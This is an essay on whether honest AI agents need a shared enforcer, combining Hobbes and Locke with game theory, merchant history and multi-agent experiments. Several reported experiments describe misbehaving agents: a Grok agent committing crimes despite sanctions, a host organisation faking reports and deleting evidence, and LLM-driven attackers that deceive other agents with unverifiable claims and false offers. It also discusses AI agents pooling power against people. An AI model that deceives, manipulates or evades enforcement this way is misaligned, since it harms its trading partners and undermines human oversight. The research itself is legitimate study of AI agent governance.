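Agent A agrees to remove the duplicate customer records from agent B's file for $1,000. The file contains 2,000 exact copies and 3,000 records that repeat a customer under a different spelling or an old address. A deletes the exact copies, reports precisely what it did, and asks for $1,000. B's owner needed one record per customer, so B thinks the contract covers all 5,000 records. It considers the job 40% done and offers $400.

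The agents disagree because the contract doesn't define "duplicate", and neither has lied. A perfect log of A's work wouldn't help, because they already agree on what A did.

A keeps the cleaned file until B pays. The file is worth $1,400 to B and nothing to A. If both agents compromise, they settle on $700. If only one compromises, the other gets the price it wanted. If both stand firm, A never gets paid and B never gets the file. Each cell gives A's gain in dollars, then B's.

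| | B compromises | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A compromises** | 700, 700 | 400, 1,000 |
| **A stands firm** | 1,000, 400 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game hawk–dove. When everyone else compromises, an agent gains by standing firm, so at first more agents do so. But once more than three sevenths of agents (about 43%) stand firm, the risk of deadlock makes compromise the better choice, so the population settles at that level. Both sides then stand firm in about 18% of disputes, and an agent gets $571 on average instead of $700.

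This loss is much smaller than Kavka's argument suggests. Refusal becomes universal only if deadlock is no worse than giving in. Suppose A could sell its work to someone else, B could buy a substitute, and each would gain $500 that way. Standing firm would then always pay better, and every dispute would end in deadlock. But because of those alternatives, each side would lose only $200 compared with a compromise.

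Most deals also produce no dispute. If 5% of deals do, deadlock ruins less than 1% of all deals in the original example. By the standard set at the beginning, those agents would benefit from a judge but don't need one. Projects that last months are different, because at least one serious disagreement may be almost certain.

### Locke's missing judge

In *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke was more optimistic than Hobbes about life without government. People in the state of nature have a moral law that reason can discover, and each of them may punish those who break it. But they lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and a power to carry out the judge's sentence. People are biased when they judge their own cases, so even the well-meaning ask for too much. Locke writes that under government the community becomes "umpire, by settled standing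 rules".

An AI agent may have no self-love, but loyalty to its owner can have the same effect. A and B each chose the reading of "duplicate" that suited its owner.

*Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature* (Barrett 2019) compares Hobbes and Locke in light of experiments on punishment in public goods games. It concludes that people need government to keep the peace among those who disagree about morality, rather than to restrain the wicked or the selfish. If the same is true of AI agents, even perfect verification of their honesty would not settle the moral disagreements that make enforcement necessary.

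*Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit* (Chung, 2022) uses game theory to show that moral disagreement, self-love and the lack of a common judge don't together guarantee that war will sometimes break out. There must also be some gap in knowledge. People may assign different probabilities to the same event, or they may not know how willing others are to use force for what they believe is right.

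Differing estimates of the odds can lead the owners to fight over the $600 between A's price and B's offer. Suppose they could fight, such as by campaigning for a boycott of each other, at a cost of $100 each. If both think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects to gain $320 after costs. No division of the $600 gives both of them that much, so they fight. If they agreed on the odds, whatever those were, their expected gains would total only $400, and both could do better by settling.

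Chung concludes that there may be a role for an "ultra-ultra-minimal state" that only repairs such gaps in knowledge. A market version might inspect disputed work and publish how similar cases ended. It would still be useful among agents verified as honest, because an agent can know that a partner never cheats without knowing how hard that partner will fight over a bill.

### What a contract cannot specify

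A and B can define "duplicate" in their next contract, but they can't foresee every question. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies the losses that result. It models a contract's language as a way of sorting possible situations into groups. The contract can set a different rule for each group but must treat all situations within a group alike. If the best action varies within a group, any single rule for that group will sometimes be wrong.

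Huang and colleagues prove that some loss then remains under every realistic system of rules, payments and penalties. They assume that, whatever the rules, there are some situations in which self-interested agents have no equilibrium at the best outcome. The loss follows almost directly from that assumption, so the result is only as convincing as the argument that real contracts fit it. They accept that the theorem fails if a contract can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic. In their example, two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can stop either agent from contributing nothing, but not from making a half-hearted effort that nobody can observe.

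The proposed remedy is to build agents that value other parties' payoffs as well as their own. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of everyone involved. If extra care would cost A's owner $100 and save B's owner $300, the total rises by $200, so A takes the extra care when λ is at least one half. In simulations with language models sharing a common resource, these agents overused the resource less and achieved more collectively than selfish ones under every type of contract tested.

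An enforcer can only enforce rules that somebody has managed to write. Honesty doesn't solve the problem of situations those rules don't cover, because an honest agent can keep every promise and still give no weight to its partner's losses. Many owners will want their agents to behave this way.

Concern for others would make deadlock between A and B much less likely. With λ at 1, only one agent in seven would stand firm in their dispute, reducing deadlock from 18% of cases to about 2%. Concern for others would help less if they disagreed about which action was best for everyone. The agents in the theorem know which situation they are in even when the contract can't distinguish it, but Kavka's honest people may also disagree about which situation they are in.

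### Sharing a database that has shrunk

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can still produce collectively unsafe outcomes when they share finite resources, such as public databases.

Suppose the market's shared database can handle 10 million queries a day, and its 10,000 agents have agreed on a limit of 1,000 each. A hardware failure cuts the capacity to 6 million, a case the agreement doesn't cover. All the agents want to do their fair share. Six thousand decide that everyone should cut back equally, and reduce their queries to 600 each. The other 4,000 believe that urgent work should be exempt and that theirs is urgent, so they stay at 1,000. No agent has broken a rule, but together they send 7.6 million queries, 27% more than the database can handle.

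The example supports the position, but it doesn't show that the agents need an enforcer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count social norms, interaction protocols and sanctions among the possible institutions. A sentence in the original agreement saying that limits fall in proportion to capacity might have been enough.

### Coordinating, judging and compelling

Honest agents still need a way to coordinate when several rules would work but they all have to follow the same one, because they can't know from good intentions alone which rule the others will choose. A published standard can meet this need without penalties, and a standard without penalties is not a shared enforcement mechanism.

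A *judge* becomes useful when agents disagree about what the rule means or how it applies. For instance, the agreement might exempt emergencies, and a hospital's agent might claim that its billing queries qualify. Someone has to decide, but the decision doesn't need to be enforced if the hospital's agent will accept it. Honest agents will often want a judge, especially since each is arguing on behalf of someone else.

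Agents need a power to *compel* only when someone would refuse to follow the rule or the ruling. Software that rejects queries above the limit is one such power. Locke says the state of nature lacks a known law, which is a way to coordinate, as well as a judge and a power to compel. Hobbes's fifth premise concerns the power to compel, so showing that honest agents need common rules or a judge is not enough to support it.

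### Promising to accept a ruling

A and B could name an arbitrator in their contract and promise to accept the ruling. *Why not anarchism?* compares this to baseball, where private arbitrators settle salary disputes between players and teams, and predicts that morally perfect people would accept such rulings peacefully. But courts can enforce the rulings in baseball, so its success doesn't show how many people would comply if nobody could make them.

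Kavka argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If compliance with the rulings is voluntary, people who value something else more than keeping promises will either not promise to comply or break that promise when a ruling threatens what they value more. If someone enforces the rulings, the arrangement amounts to a government.

The point about broken promises is weak when honest agents dispute a sum of money. If agent A promised to accept the arbitrator's figure and then withheld the file to get more money, it would be cheating for gain. A may sincerely believe the ruling is wrong, but it knew when it promised that arbitrators make mistakes.

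An honest agent might have a better reason to refuse if the arbitrator ordered it to do something it considered seriously wrong, such as handing over customers' medical records as evidence. The agents can make such conflicts rarer by agreeing that the arbitrator may only award money.

Owners are a bigger problem, because an agent's honesty is no evidence that its owner is honest. Suppose the arbitrator awards A the full $1,000, and B's owner orders B not to pay. B can refuse to lie about the order, but it can't pay with money that its owner has withdrawn. Even if B still had the money, paying would mean disobeying the owner it is supposed to serve, and few owners would deploy an agent that did that.

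Some owners will comply out of self-interest. Suppose an owner expects to make 50 more deals and would earn an extra $20 on each by being known for accepting rulings. Refusing to hand over the disputed $600 would lose that owner $1,000. An owner who is about to leave the market has no such reason to pay.

A and B can protect themselves by having B put $1,000 in escrow, an account that neither side controls, before A starts work. The arbitrator's ruling then releases the money, and an order from B's owner comes too late to stop it. Escrow does compel payment, but it requires no central authority or population-wide mechanism, because two agents can arrange it for a single deal and other pairs can choose different arbitrators. Both agents do have to trust whoever holds the money.

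Escrow only works for sums that the parties can set aside beforehand. It can't make A clean the remaining 3,000 records, or stop an owner who rejects a ruling on the database from sending 1,000 queries a day. Stopping that owner requires controlling every user's access to the database, including users who never agreed to arbitration.

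## Enforcement by the agents themselves

Escrow can protect a single deal, but rules for a whole market also have to bind agents that never agreed to arbitration. Merchants and farmers have sometimes enforced such rules among themselves, without the ruler Hobbes thought necessary. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do the same.

### A judge who cannot compel payment

A merchant at a medieval fair could sell bad cloth and be far away before the buyer noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how merchants might trust one another even if no court could reach a cheat who had left. Their traders play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. Because they never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about other traders' deals, they always cheat if left to themselves.

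The model then adds a judge who keeps records but can't make anyone pay. Each deal has up to five steps:

1. Both traders pay the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has ever refused to pay damages.
2. If both have paid the fee and both records are clean, they trade honestly. Otherwise they refuse to cooperate.
3. If one trader cheats, the other can complain to the judge at its own expense.
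4. The judge hears the case and awards damages to an honest victim.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay. If it refuses, the judge puts this on its permanent record.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent gains 1 unit more from honest trade than from mutual defection, and another 1 unit if it cheats an honest partner. Suppose the fee is 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5, and an agent expects to make 19 more deals. A clean record is then worth 19 × 0.9, or about 17 units.

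Any award between 1 and 17 units will work. A smaller award wouldn't deter cheating, and a cheat would rather lose its clean record than pay a larger one. An award of 4.5 units compensates the victim in full, including the cost of the complaint. All strategic agents then trade honestly, and each earns 3.9 per deal instead of 4.

The arrangement can work even when costs are much higher. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating is seven times as profitable as honest trade, fees take a third of honest profits, and half the value of any payment disappears in the transfer. Traders still behave honestly if they value the next deal at least 90% as much as the present one.

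The judge decides who has cheated, but the traders do all the punishing by refusing to cooperate. A defector would ignore the award, but it could cheat only one partner before the others refused to deal with it. The arrangement also depends on agents keeping the same names, since an agent that can buy a new name for 5 units has no reason to pay an award of 6.

States eventually replaced private judges, and Milgrom and colleagues attribute this to cost. If a court can seize property, traders don't have to pay a fee to check records before every deal. Software can look up a record for almost nothing, so this reason for a central court is weaker for AI agents.

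The historical evidence supports private judges less than the model does. Milgrom and colleagues based the model partly on the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* also notes doubts that the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. The model still shows that private judges could work, but its best-known historical example no longer supports it.

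The fairs don't support the case for a single ruler either. Merchants could often choose between the count's courts, town courts and church courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition encouraged impartial judgments. Outside their own territory, the counts negotiated treaties with neighbouring rulers to protect travelling merchants. In 1149 the count offered to help the French regent march against a nobleman who had seized merchants' goods. When men from Piacenza robbed merchants in Italy in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation.

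### Who pays for punishment

Suppose a defector overloads the shared database, and each of the 10,000 agents loses 0.01 units, or 100 units in total. Any agent could prevent this loss by using 2 units of its own to investigate and fine the defector. The population would gain 98 units overall, but the agent that acted would lose 1.99. Each agent therefore has a reason to leave punishment to others, which is called the *second-order problem*. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004) describes punishment as a public good and carrying it out as "another dilemma game".

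One solution is to punish agents that fail to punish. But doing so is also a burden, so the agents need a further threat against those that leave it to others, and so on without end. Dixit finds this solution somewhat unsatisfactory and points out that many people will punish antisocial behaviour even when doing so leaves them worse off. AI agents may lack this instinct. Developers could train it into them, but owners would then have a reason to choose agents that leave the punishing to others.

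The problem is much smaller when punishing a cheat also protects the punisher. With the payoffs used here, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat gets 3 instead of 0. But if an agent overloads the database and still delivers good work to its customers, anyone who refuses to trade with it gets 3 instead of 4. Agents will therefore readily shun cheats, but they may keep trading with agents that misuse the database.

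Even against cheats, enforcement needs somebody to check records and make complaints. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model gives traders a reason to do both. Traders pay the fee to check a partner's record because those who haven't paid can't complain, so their partners cheat them. Victims complain because they can collect damages. But damages reward false complaints too. Dixit suggests sending fines to a third party instead of the accuser, or excluding the cheat instead. A market could compromise by giving the victim just enough to cover the cost of complaining.

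### How far self-enforcement reaches

Self-enforcement becomes harder as a trading group grows. In Dixit's *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003), traders are separated by varying geographic, business or social distances. Distant partners offer larger gains, but traders meet them less often, and news of cheating is less likely to reach them.

Without outside enforcement, traders then stay honest only with close neighbours, and everyone is honest only if the whole trading world is small enough. Beyond that size, further growth tends to reduce the amount of honest trade. A cheat's next partner is more likely to be someone who hasn't heard about the cheating, so it becomes tempting to cheat even a neighbour. External enforcement is worth its cost only in a large enough world, and even there traders may be no better off than in a small community that governs itself.

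The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ran into this limit. They reported cheats to one another by letter and rarely hired anyone outside their own community, though Dixit thinks hiring outsiders would have been very profitable if the traders could have prevented cheating.

The diamond trade has grown without a single court for all traders. Twenty trading centres, known as bourses, each arbitrate their own disputes. The New York bourse alone has about 2,000 members. If a dealer refuses to pay an award, every bourse displays the dealer's name and photograph. In Dixit's simplest model of this arrangement, the cost of monitoring a trade rises in proportion to its distance from the monitor. Replacing one monitor with ten local ones then cuts the total cost to a tenth, not counting the cost of sharing news.

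AI agents can send news to 10,000 others almost instantly, so communication limits them much less than it limited the Maghribi traders. They still have to establish whether an accusation is true. Agents that check contracts could probably judge a complaint about a contract check better than agents that clean data could. The market could therefore follow the diamond dealers' example, with a small tribunal for each kind of service and a shared list of unpaid awards.

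### Commons that users govern

Trade is the easier case for self-enforcement, because traders can exclude a cheat from future deals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the harder case of common resources such as irrigation water and forests. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) cites large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests around the world as evidence against the assumption that governments always protect resources better than users do. In experiments, people also took less from a common resource when they could talk to one another, even though nothing they said was binding.

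Some self-governed commons are very old. According to Power Explained, the Swiss village of Törbel has had formal rules for its pastures, forests and water since 1483, and farmers in Alicante and Murcia have run their irrigation through water courts with elected officials.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features that such institutions share. It is clear who may use the resource, most users can take part in changing the rules, and monitors answer at least partly to the users. Those who break the rules are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness of the offence. For the database, the agents' owners could vote on the query limit and pay a few agents to watch the log. An offender might lose access for an hour the first time and for a month if it kept offending.

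In an interview quoted in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014), Ostrom said that people without trust won't cooperate, no matter how much force others threaten, "unless immediately facing a gun". She thought trust produces much of the cooperation that Hobbes attributed to a common power. But the commons she studied also had monitors and penalties, so they are examples of shared enforcement without an outside ruler.

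These principles come from institutions that lasted, so they don't show how often self-government fails. Villagers also know their neighbours and can't return under new names. Both the villages and the database can limit who uses the resource, but nobody can do that for the open web.

### Farms that refuse to trade with selfish farms

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang asks whether agents can uphold a costly rule without a judge or common record. The agents in the model are farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Before trading, each reads the other's principles and can refuse to trade. Each then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in growth. Some farms die, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to fill the vacant places with new farms, which inherit their principles.

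If every farm trades with every other, simple altruism dies out. A farm that sends half its beer to humans can invest only half as much as a selfish farm, so it spreads half as fast.

Suppose that all the farms also refuse to trade with any farm that doesn't share. At first, a selfish newcomer can't trade. But a farm that keeps sharing and stops refusing selfish partners loses nothing, because nobody checks whether it refuses them, and it can make trades that the others turn down. Refusal therefore gradually disappears, and selfish farms can spread. A further rule against trading with farms that don't refuse selfish partners has the same second-order problem, because nobody checks whether farms follow that rule either.

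Strict enforcers avoid the problem by refusing any partner whose principles are less demanding than their own, and they count this refusal among those principles. If a few farms drop any of the principles, they can trade only with one another, so they soon die out.

But this protection fails against a larger group. If a share *u* of the farms is selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests everything it makes. A strict enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests only the fraction 1 − *s* that it doesn't send to humans. The selfish farms grow faster once *u* exceeds

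(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

If enforcers share half their beer, this threshold is one third. Selfish farms can take over once they exceed that share of the population, while strict enforcers need more than two thirds to regain control. Farms' principles keep changing at random, so the population will eventually cross both thresholds, but selfish farms are in control for far longer. With ten farms and very rare changes, Chassang's formula implies that strict enforcers are in control only about 0.2% of the time. With 100 farms, they are almost never in control.

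*Pragmatic enforcers* share beer with humans and refuse selfish partners only when there are enough of them. They start refusing once they make up at least half the population. If they send at most half their beer to humans, they start sharing when they reach two thirds of the population or later. As a minority they behave like selfish farms, so they don't die out. Chassang proves that, if changes are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time. This is much better than almost never, but humans can still get nothing for long periods.

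Chassang then ran simulations with 100 farms, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to make each farm's decisions and revise its principles. All the farms in a run started with the same principles. The table shows averages from ten runs of 100 rounds for each set of principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
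| Also refuse partners that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Strict enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Strict enforcers kept sharing for longer than the first two groups, but their sharing then fell more steeply. They also refused so many trades that humans received hardly more beer than from farms with the simpler refusal rule. In the last 20 rounds, farms in the first three groups sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers, which never stopped sharing entirely in the simulation, did better throughout than the two other groups that refused trades. But their sharing declined too, so none of the four sets of principles preserved the rule.

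Honest trade may be easier to preserve than this rule, because agents that trade honestly benefit one another, whereas beer sent to humans does nothing for the farms. The simulation replaced 40% of farms each round and gave each farm a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten, to make the population evolve quickly. The results are therefore better evidence of which principles last longer than of how soon they would fail in a real market. They are most relevant to rules that protect outsiders, such as a ban on filling the open web with junk.

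The model's largest limitation is its assumption that every farm can read its partner's real principles. Every farm can therefore tell which others are selfish, which makes Hobbes's second premise false in the model. If a selfish farm could display a strict enforcer's principles, the enforcers would trade with it, and it would grow twice as fast as they do. Chassang acknowledges that even if a developer publishes an agent's principles, outsiders may find it hard to check that the agent applies them to every decision. The model thus shows only what agents could do if verification worked.

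Chassang also suggests training agents to recognise misconduct, keep evidence of it and report it, since no central monitor can watch every deal. Burgess (2026) warns in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that a central authority could take over a system in which agents report on one another.

### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a different form of shared enforcement in November 2026. They built a simulated town, modelled on an earlier one called Emergence World, in which ten agents could work, talk, vote and commit four kinds of crime. All ten used the same Grok model. The researchers chose Grok as the worst case because the Grok agents in Emergence World had been extremely violent. They ran the simulation 79 times across four studies.

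The town used CoordX, a protocol that lets several parties keep a shared record without a central server. Agents sign each action with a secret key, and software can check the signed entry against fixed rules before the action takes effect.

Signing alone made no clear difference. In the first study, agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run without the record and 8.7 with it, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. When the software also rejected every crime, it blocked 87 attempts in three runs and no crimes took place. Some other runs allowed a limited number of each crime. In one, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, so an incomplete list of forbidden acts may only lead agents to other harmful ones.

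The second study compared blocking crimes with punishing them afterwards. Over five runs of each kind, there were 191 crimes without enforcement, 267 when witnesses had to prove a crime, 260 when the signed record could prove it, and none when the software blocked crimes. Punishment had little chance to work, because agents could report a crime only at the police station, and they rarely did.

In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. The signed record proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. Total crimes were 118 with the record and 154 without it. However, the agents knew which kind of proof applied, so it's unclear whether the proof itself or their knowledge of it explains the difference.

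Sanctions hardly affected the main offender. An agent named Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime one game hour later. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

This doesn't show that AI agents ignore penalties, because a strategic agent would have kept offending too. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was only about 69 points, even when the record proved every report. Agents would have had to report 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain from intimidation.

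Anchor behaved much like a defector. In its reasoning, it treated reports as more conflict rather than as a downside, so it might have ignored a larger penalty as well. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when witnesses had to supply the proof and 11 when the record supplied it, which suggests that more certain proof may deter agents that are less committed to conflict.

### When the host cheats

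In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town, and all the agents relied on it. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In half the runs, the organisation that owned Anchor hosted the town, checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other half, each organisation checked every action on its own computer, and an action took effect only if both organisations other than the agent's own accepted it. Proof of a crime also had to come from organisations other than the accused agent's.

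The researchers also programmed Anchor's organisation to cheat in half the runs of each kind. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against innocent agents. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

| Who checked actions | Crimes committed | Attempts blocked | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
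| Shared record, no cheating | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints about crimes its agents had committed. The central and shared systems protected the agents equally well when the host was honest. The advantage of the shared record is that nobody needs to know whether the host is honest.

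The zeros in the table follow from the design. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected them and treated them as checks that the experiment was working. The zeros show that the software worked as intended against three specific cheats. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their predictions before the main runs and published all the data, which reduces the risk of selective reporting. But they didn't let the agents attack the protocol itself.

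The other organisations' agents responded to the cheating host by filing more complaints, which rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents. The researchers had expected the other organisations' agents to stop filing useless complaints or to strike back. This result comes from only one model over two game days, but it gives little reason to expect agents to notice and correct a corrupt enforcer on their own.

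The method would need changes before it could work in a market of 10,000 owners. If every owner had to accept every action, one broken computer could stop all trade, and a dishonest owner could block a rival's lawful actions. The experiment didn't test that kind of cheating. Majority approval would avoid both problems, but only if an owner couldn't gain extra votes by registering more names.

### Rules without a ruler

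A shared record with fixed rules is a shared enforcement mechanism, so it is consistent with Hobbes's fifth premise. It does refute the stronger claim that people, or agents, have to give all their power to one ruler. The human cases and Chassang's farms support the same conclusion, although they divide the work of enforcement differently.

| | Who makes the rules | Who judges | Who imposes the penalty |
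|---|---|---|---|
| Law merchant model | Merchants | One judge | Every trader, by refusing to cooperate |
| Diamond trade | The bourses | Each bourse's arbitrators | Dealers, by avoiding those on display |
| Spanish irrigation | Farmers | Elected water courts | The water courts |
| Chassang's farms | Each farm, from common starting principles | Each trading partner | Each trading partner, by refusing |
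| Shared record | The organisations together | Every other organisation's computer | None needed, because the action fails |

Chassang's farms come closest to having no shared enforcement mechanism, since each farm acts only on its own principles. But refusal protects sharing only while most farms follow the same rule, and in the simulations they gradually stopped doing so.

Central bodies are hardest to replace when agents have to interpret or change rules. Agents can use a shared record to count queries, but not to decide whether "duplicate" covers two spellings of a customer's name. If a hardware failure cuts the database's capacity, somebody has to approve a new limit. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept that people must still agree on what the software forbids, and that courts and regulators must still deal with the organisations behind the agents.

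Someone also has to carry out what the record allows. In the fourth study, the simulation's program did this reliably. The operator of a real database could ignore the record and serve a favoured customer's extra queries. The other owners might then have proof of the violation, but they would need a court, a deposit or a rival database to make the operator stop.

The owners could still keep any central body small. For example, their own computers could enforce the query limit, and the owners could elect a panel to change the limit and hear disputes, as the Spanish farmers elected the officials of their water courts.

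## Experiments with a common enforcer

An elected panel that only adjusts a query limit is a very weak enforcer. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued for a much stronger one. He expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, and points out that laws against them matter little if nobody enforces them. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI agents, working with humans, pool their power to stop any agent that exploits the others.

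The idea borrows from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups band together to resist domination by their strongest members. In Hendrycks's version, the many use their strength jointly against the few instead of handing it to a sovereign, as in Hobbes. This works only while no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined. Agents that can unite against a selfish AI could also unite against people, so Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, says that humans must keep their relationship with the AI Leviathan transparent and symbiotic, or risk losing control.

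Locke objected to absolute monarchs of the kind Hobbes wanted. He compared people who accept one to people who guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions. He argued that people in the state of nature lack an impartial judge, and that an absolute monarch can't be one because he judges his own case and his subjects have nobody to appeal to. They remain in the state of nature with him, except that he commands an army.

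This objection is weaker the more the agents gain from an enforcer. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, honest agents that keep dealing when 1% of agents defect earn 3.96 units per round instead of 4, so even a perfect enforcer would add only 0.04 units for each. If a corrupt enforcer would take 2 units per round from every agent, a 2% chance of corruption cancels that benefit. But if the agents would otherwise all guard and earn 3 units, the enforcer would add a full unit for each, and they should accept it unless the chance of corruption exceeds 50%.

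### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played one another in a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two related games, with instructions to maximise their own points. The study covers more than 50,000 decisions.

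Under *repetition*, a player kept the same partner and had an 80% chance of another round. Under *reputation*, a player met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. *Contracts* attached payments to actions, such as compensation from a player that defected. Under *mediation*, players could let a third party choose their actions. The players themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, and the experiment's software carried out the winning design.

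A mediator can work even among purely selfish agents. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, if B delegates, A gets 4 by delegating too and 3 by defecting. If B doesn't delegate, A gets the same payoff whether it delegates or defects, which is 3 if B defects and 5 if B cooperates. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

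The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulated population switched to the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of partners' partners | 23% | Not calculated |
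| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can in principle sustain full cooperation, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The differences between mechanisms therefore reflect how well current models use each one.

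Repeated interaction requires no enforcer, and it worked nearly as well as contracts after selection. But two agents in a market of 10,000 rarely meet twice, so agents without an enforcer would have to rely on reputation, which worked worst. The models did punish bad records, defecting in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record benefited an agent very little.

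Contracts and mediators don't require a central authority, since the players of each game chose their own. But like escrow, they need a third party to carry them out. In these games, the third party was software that made no mistakes, charged nothing and had no interests of its own.

### A market with a court

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested a wider range of enforcers in a small barter market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents traded with seven to nine neighbours, remembered how each had behaved, and could send private and public messages. Ng and Shen told the agents they had no obligation to cooperate.

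After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added four agents programmed to always cheat. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, by which time cheats made up 47% of the population. The table shows the average earnings of the original agents.

| Added rule | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 47% cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
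| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The software mediator prevented cheating by exchanging the goods itself when both sides of a trade delegated to it. It charged nothing, and agents used it for 58% of their trades.

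The court worked by deterrence. A victim paid 1 unit to file a complaint, and a guilty defendant paid 5, 3 of which went to the victim. Under the worst-performing rule, agents could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another agent. Ng and Shen blame the second-order problem, because agents left punishment to others and the filing fee discouraged complaints.

That would explain why a court didn't help, but not why it did harm. Agents that ignored the court should have earned about as much as agents without one, but the agents with a court earned a third less even before the first cheat arrived. They may have used the court and the punishments against one another, or the runs may have differed by chance. Ng and Shen ran the market only once under each rule. In a later run with the mediator and clumsier attackers, earnings were 14% higher than in the original run. Ng and Shen think those attackers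 happened to help trade, but chance differences of that size would account for most of the gap in earnings between the mediator and the next best rule.

The central regulator watched all trades and issued warnings, then fines of 2 to 6 units, then suspensions. It did not affect earnings while there were no cheats. By the last 50 rounds, agents under the regulator earned 13% more than agents with no added rule, and their earnings were the most equal of any group.

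However, agents with no added rule also did well. They earned 89% as much in the last 50 rounds as in the first 50, although nearly half the population were cheats by then. Hobbes's fourth premise was false in this market, where agents dealt repeatedly with a few neighbours and could warn one another. A market of 10,000 strangers lacks the safeguard of repeated dealings.

Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than having no rule in this experiment. Each trade needed its own proposal, review and signature, and agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts. They also broke 21% of the signed contracts that came due. An enforcement mechanism that slows down every deal can harm honest agents more than the cheating it prevents would.

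Ng and Shen then attacked the market that had the mediator, using cheating agents controlled by a language model. They rewrote the attackers' instructions six times, and the most damaging version cut the original agents' earnings by 13%. Under that version, the attackers targeted the other agents rather than the mediator. They sent private messages that cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made attractive offers they never meant to honour.

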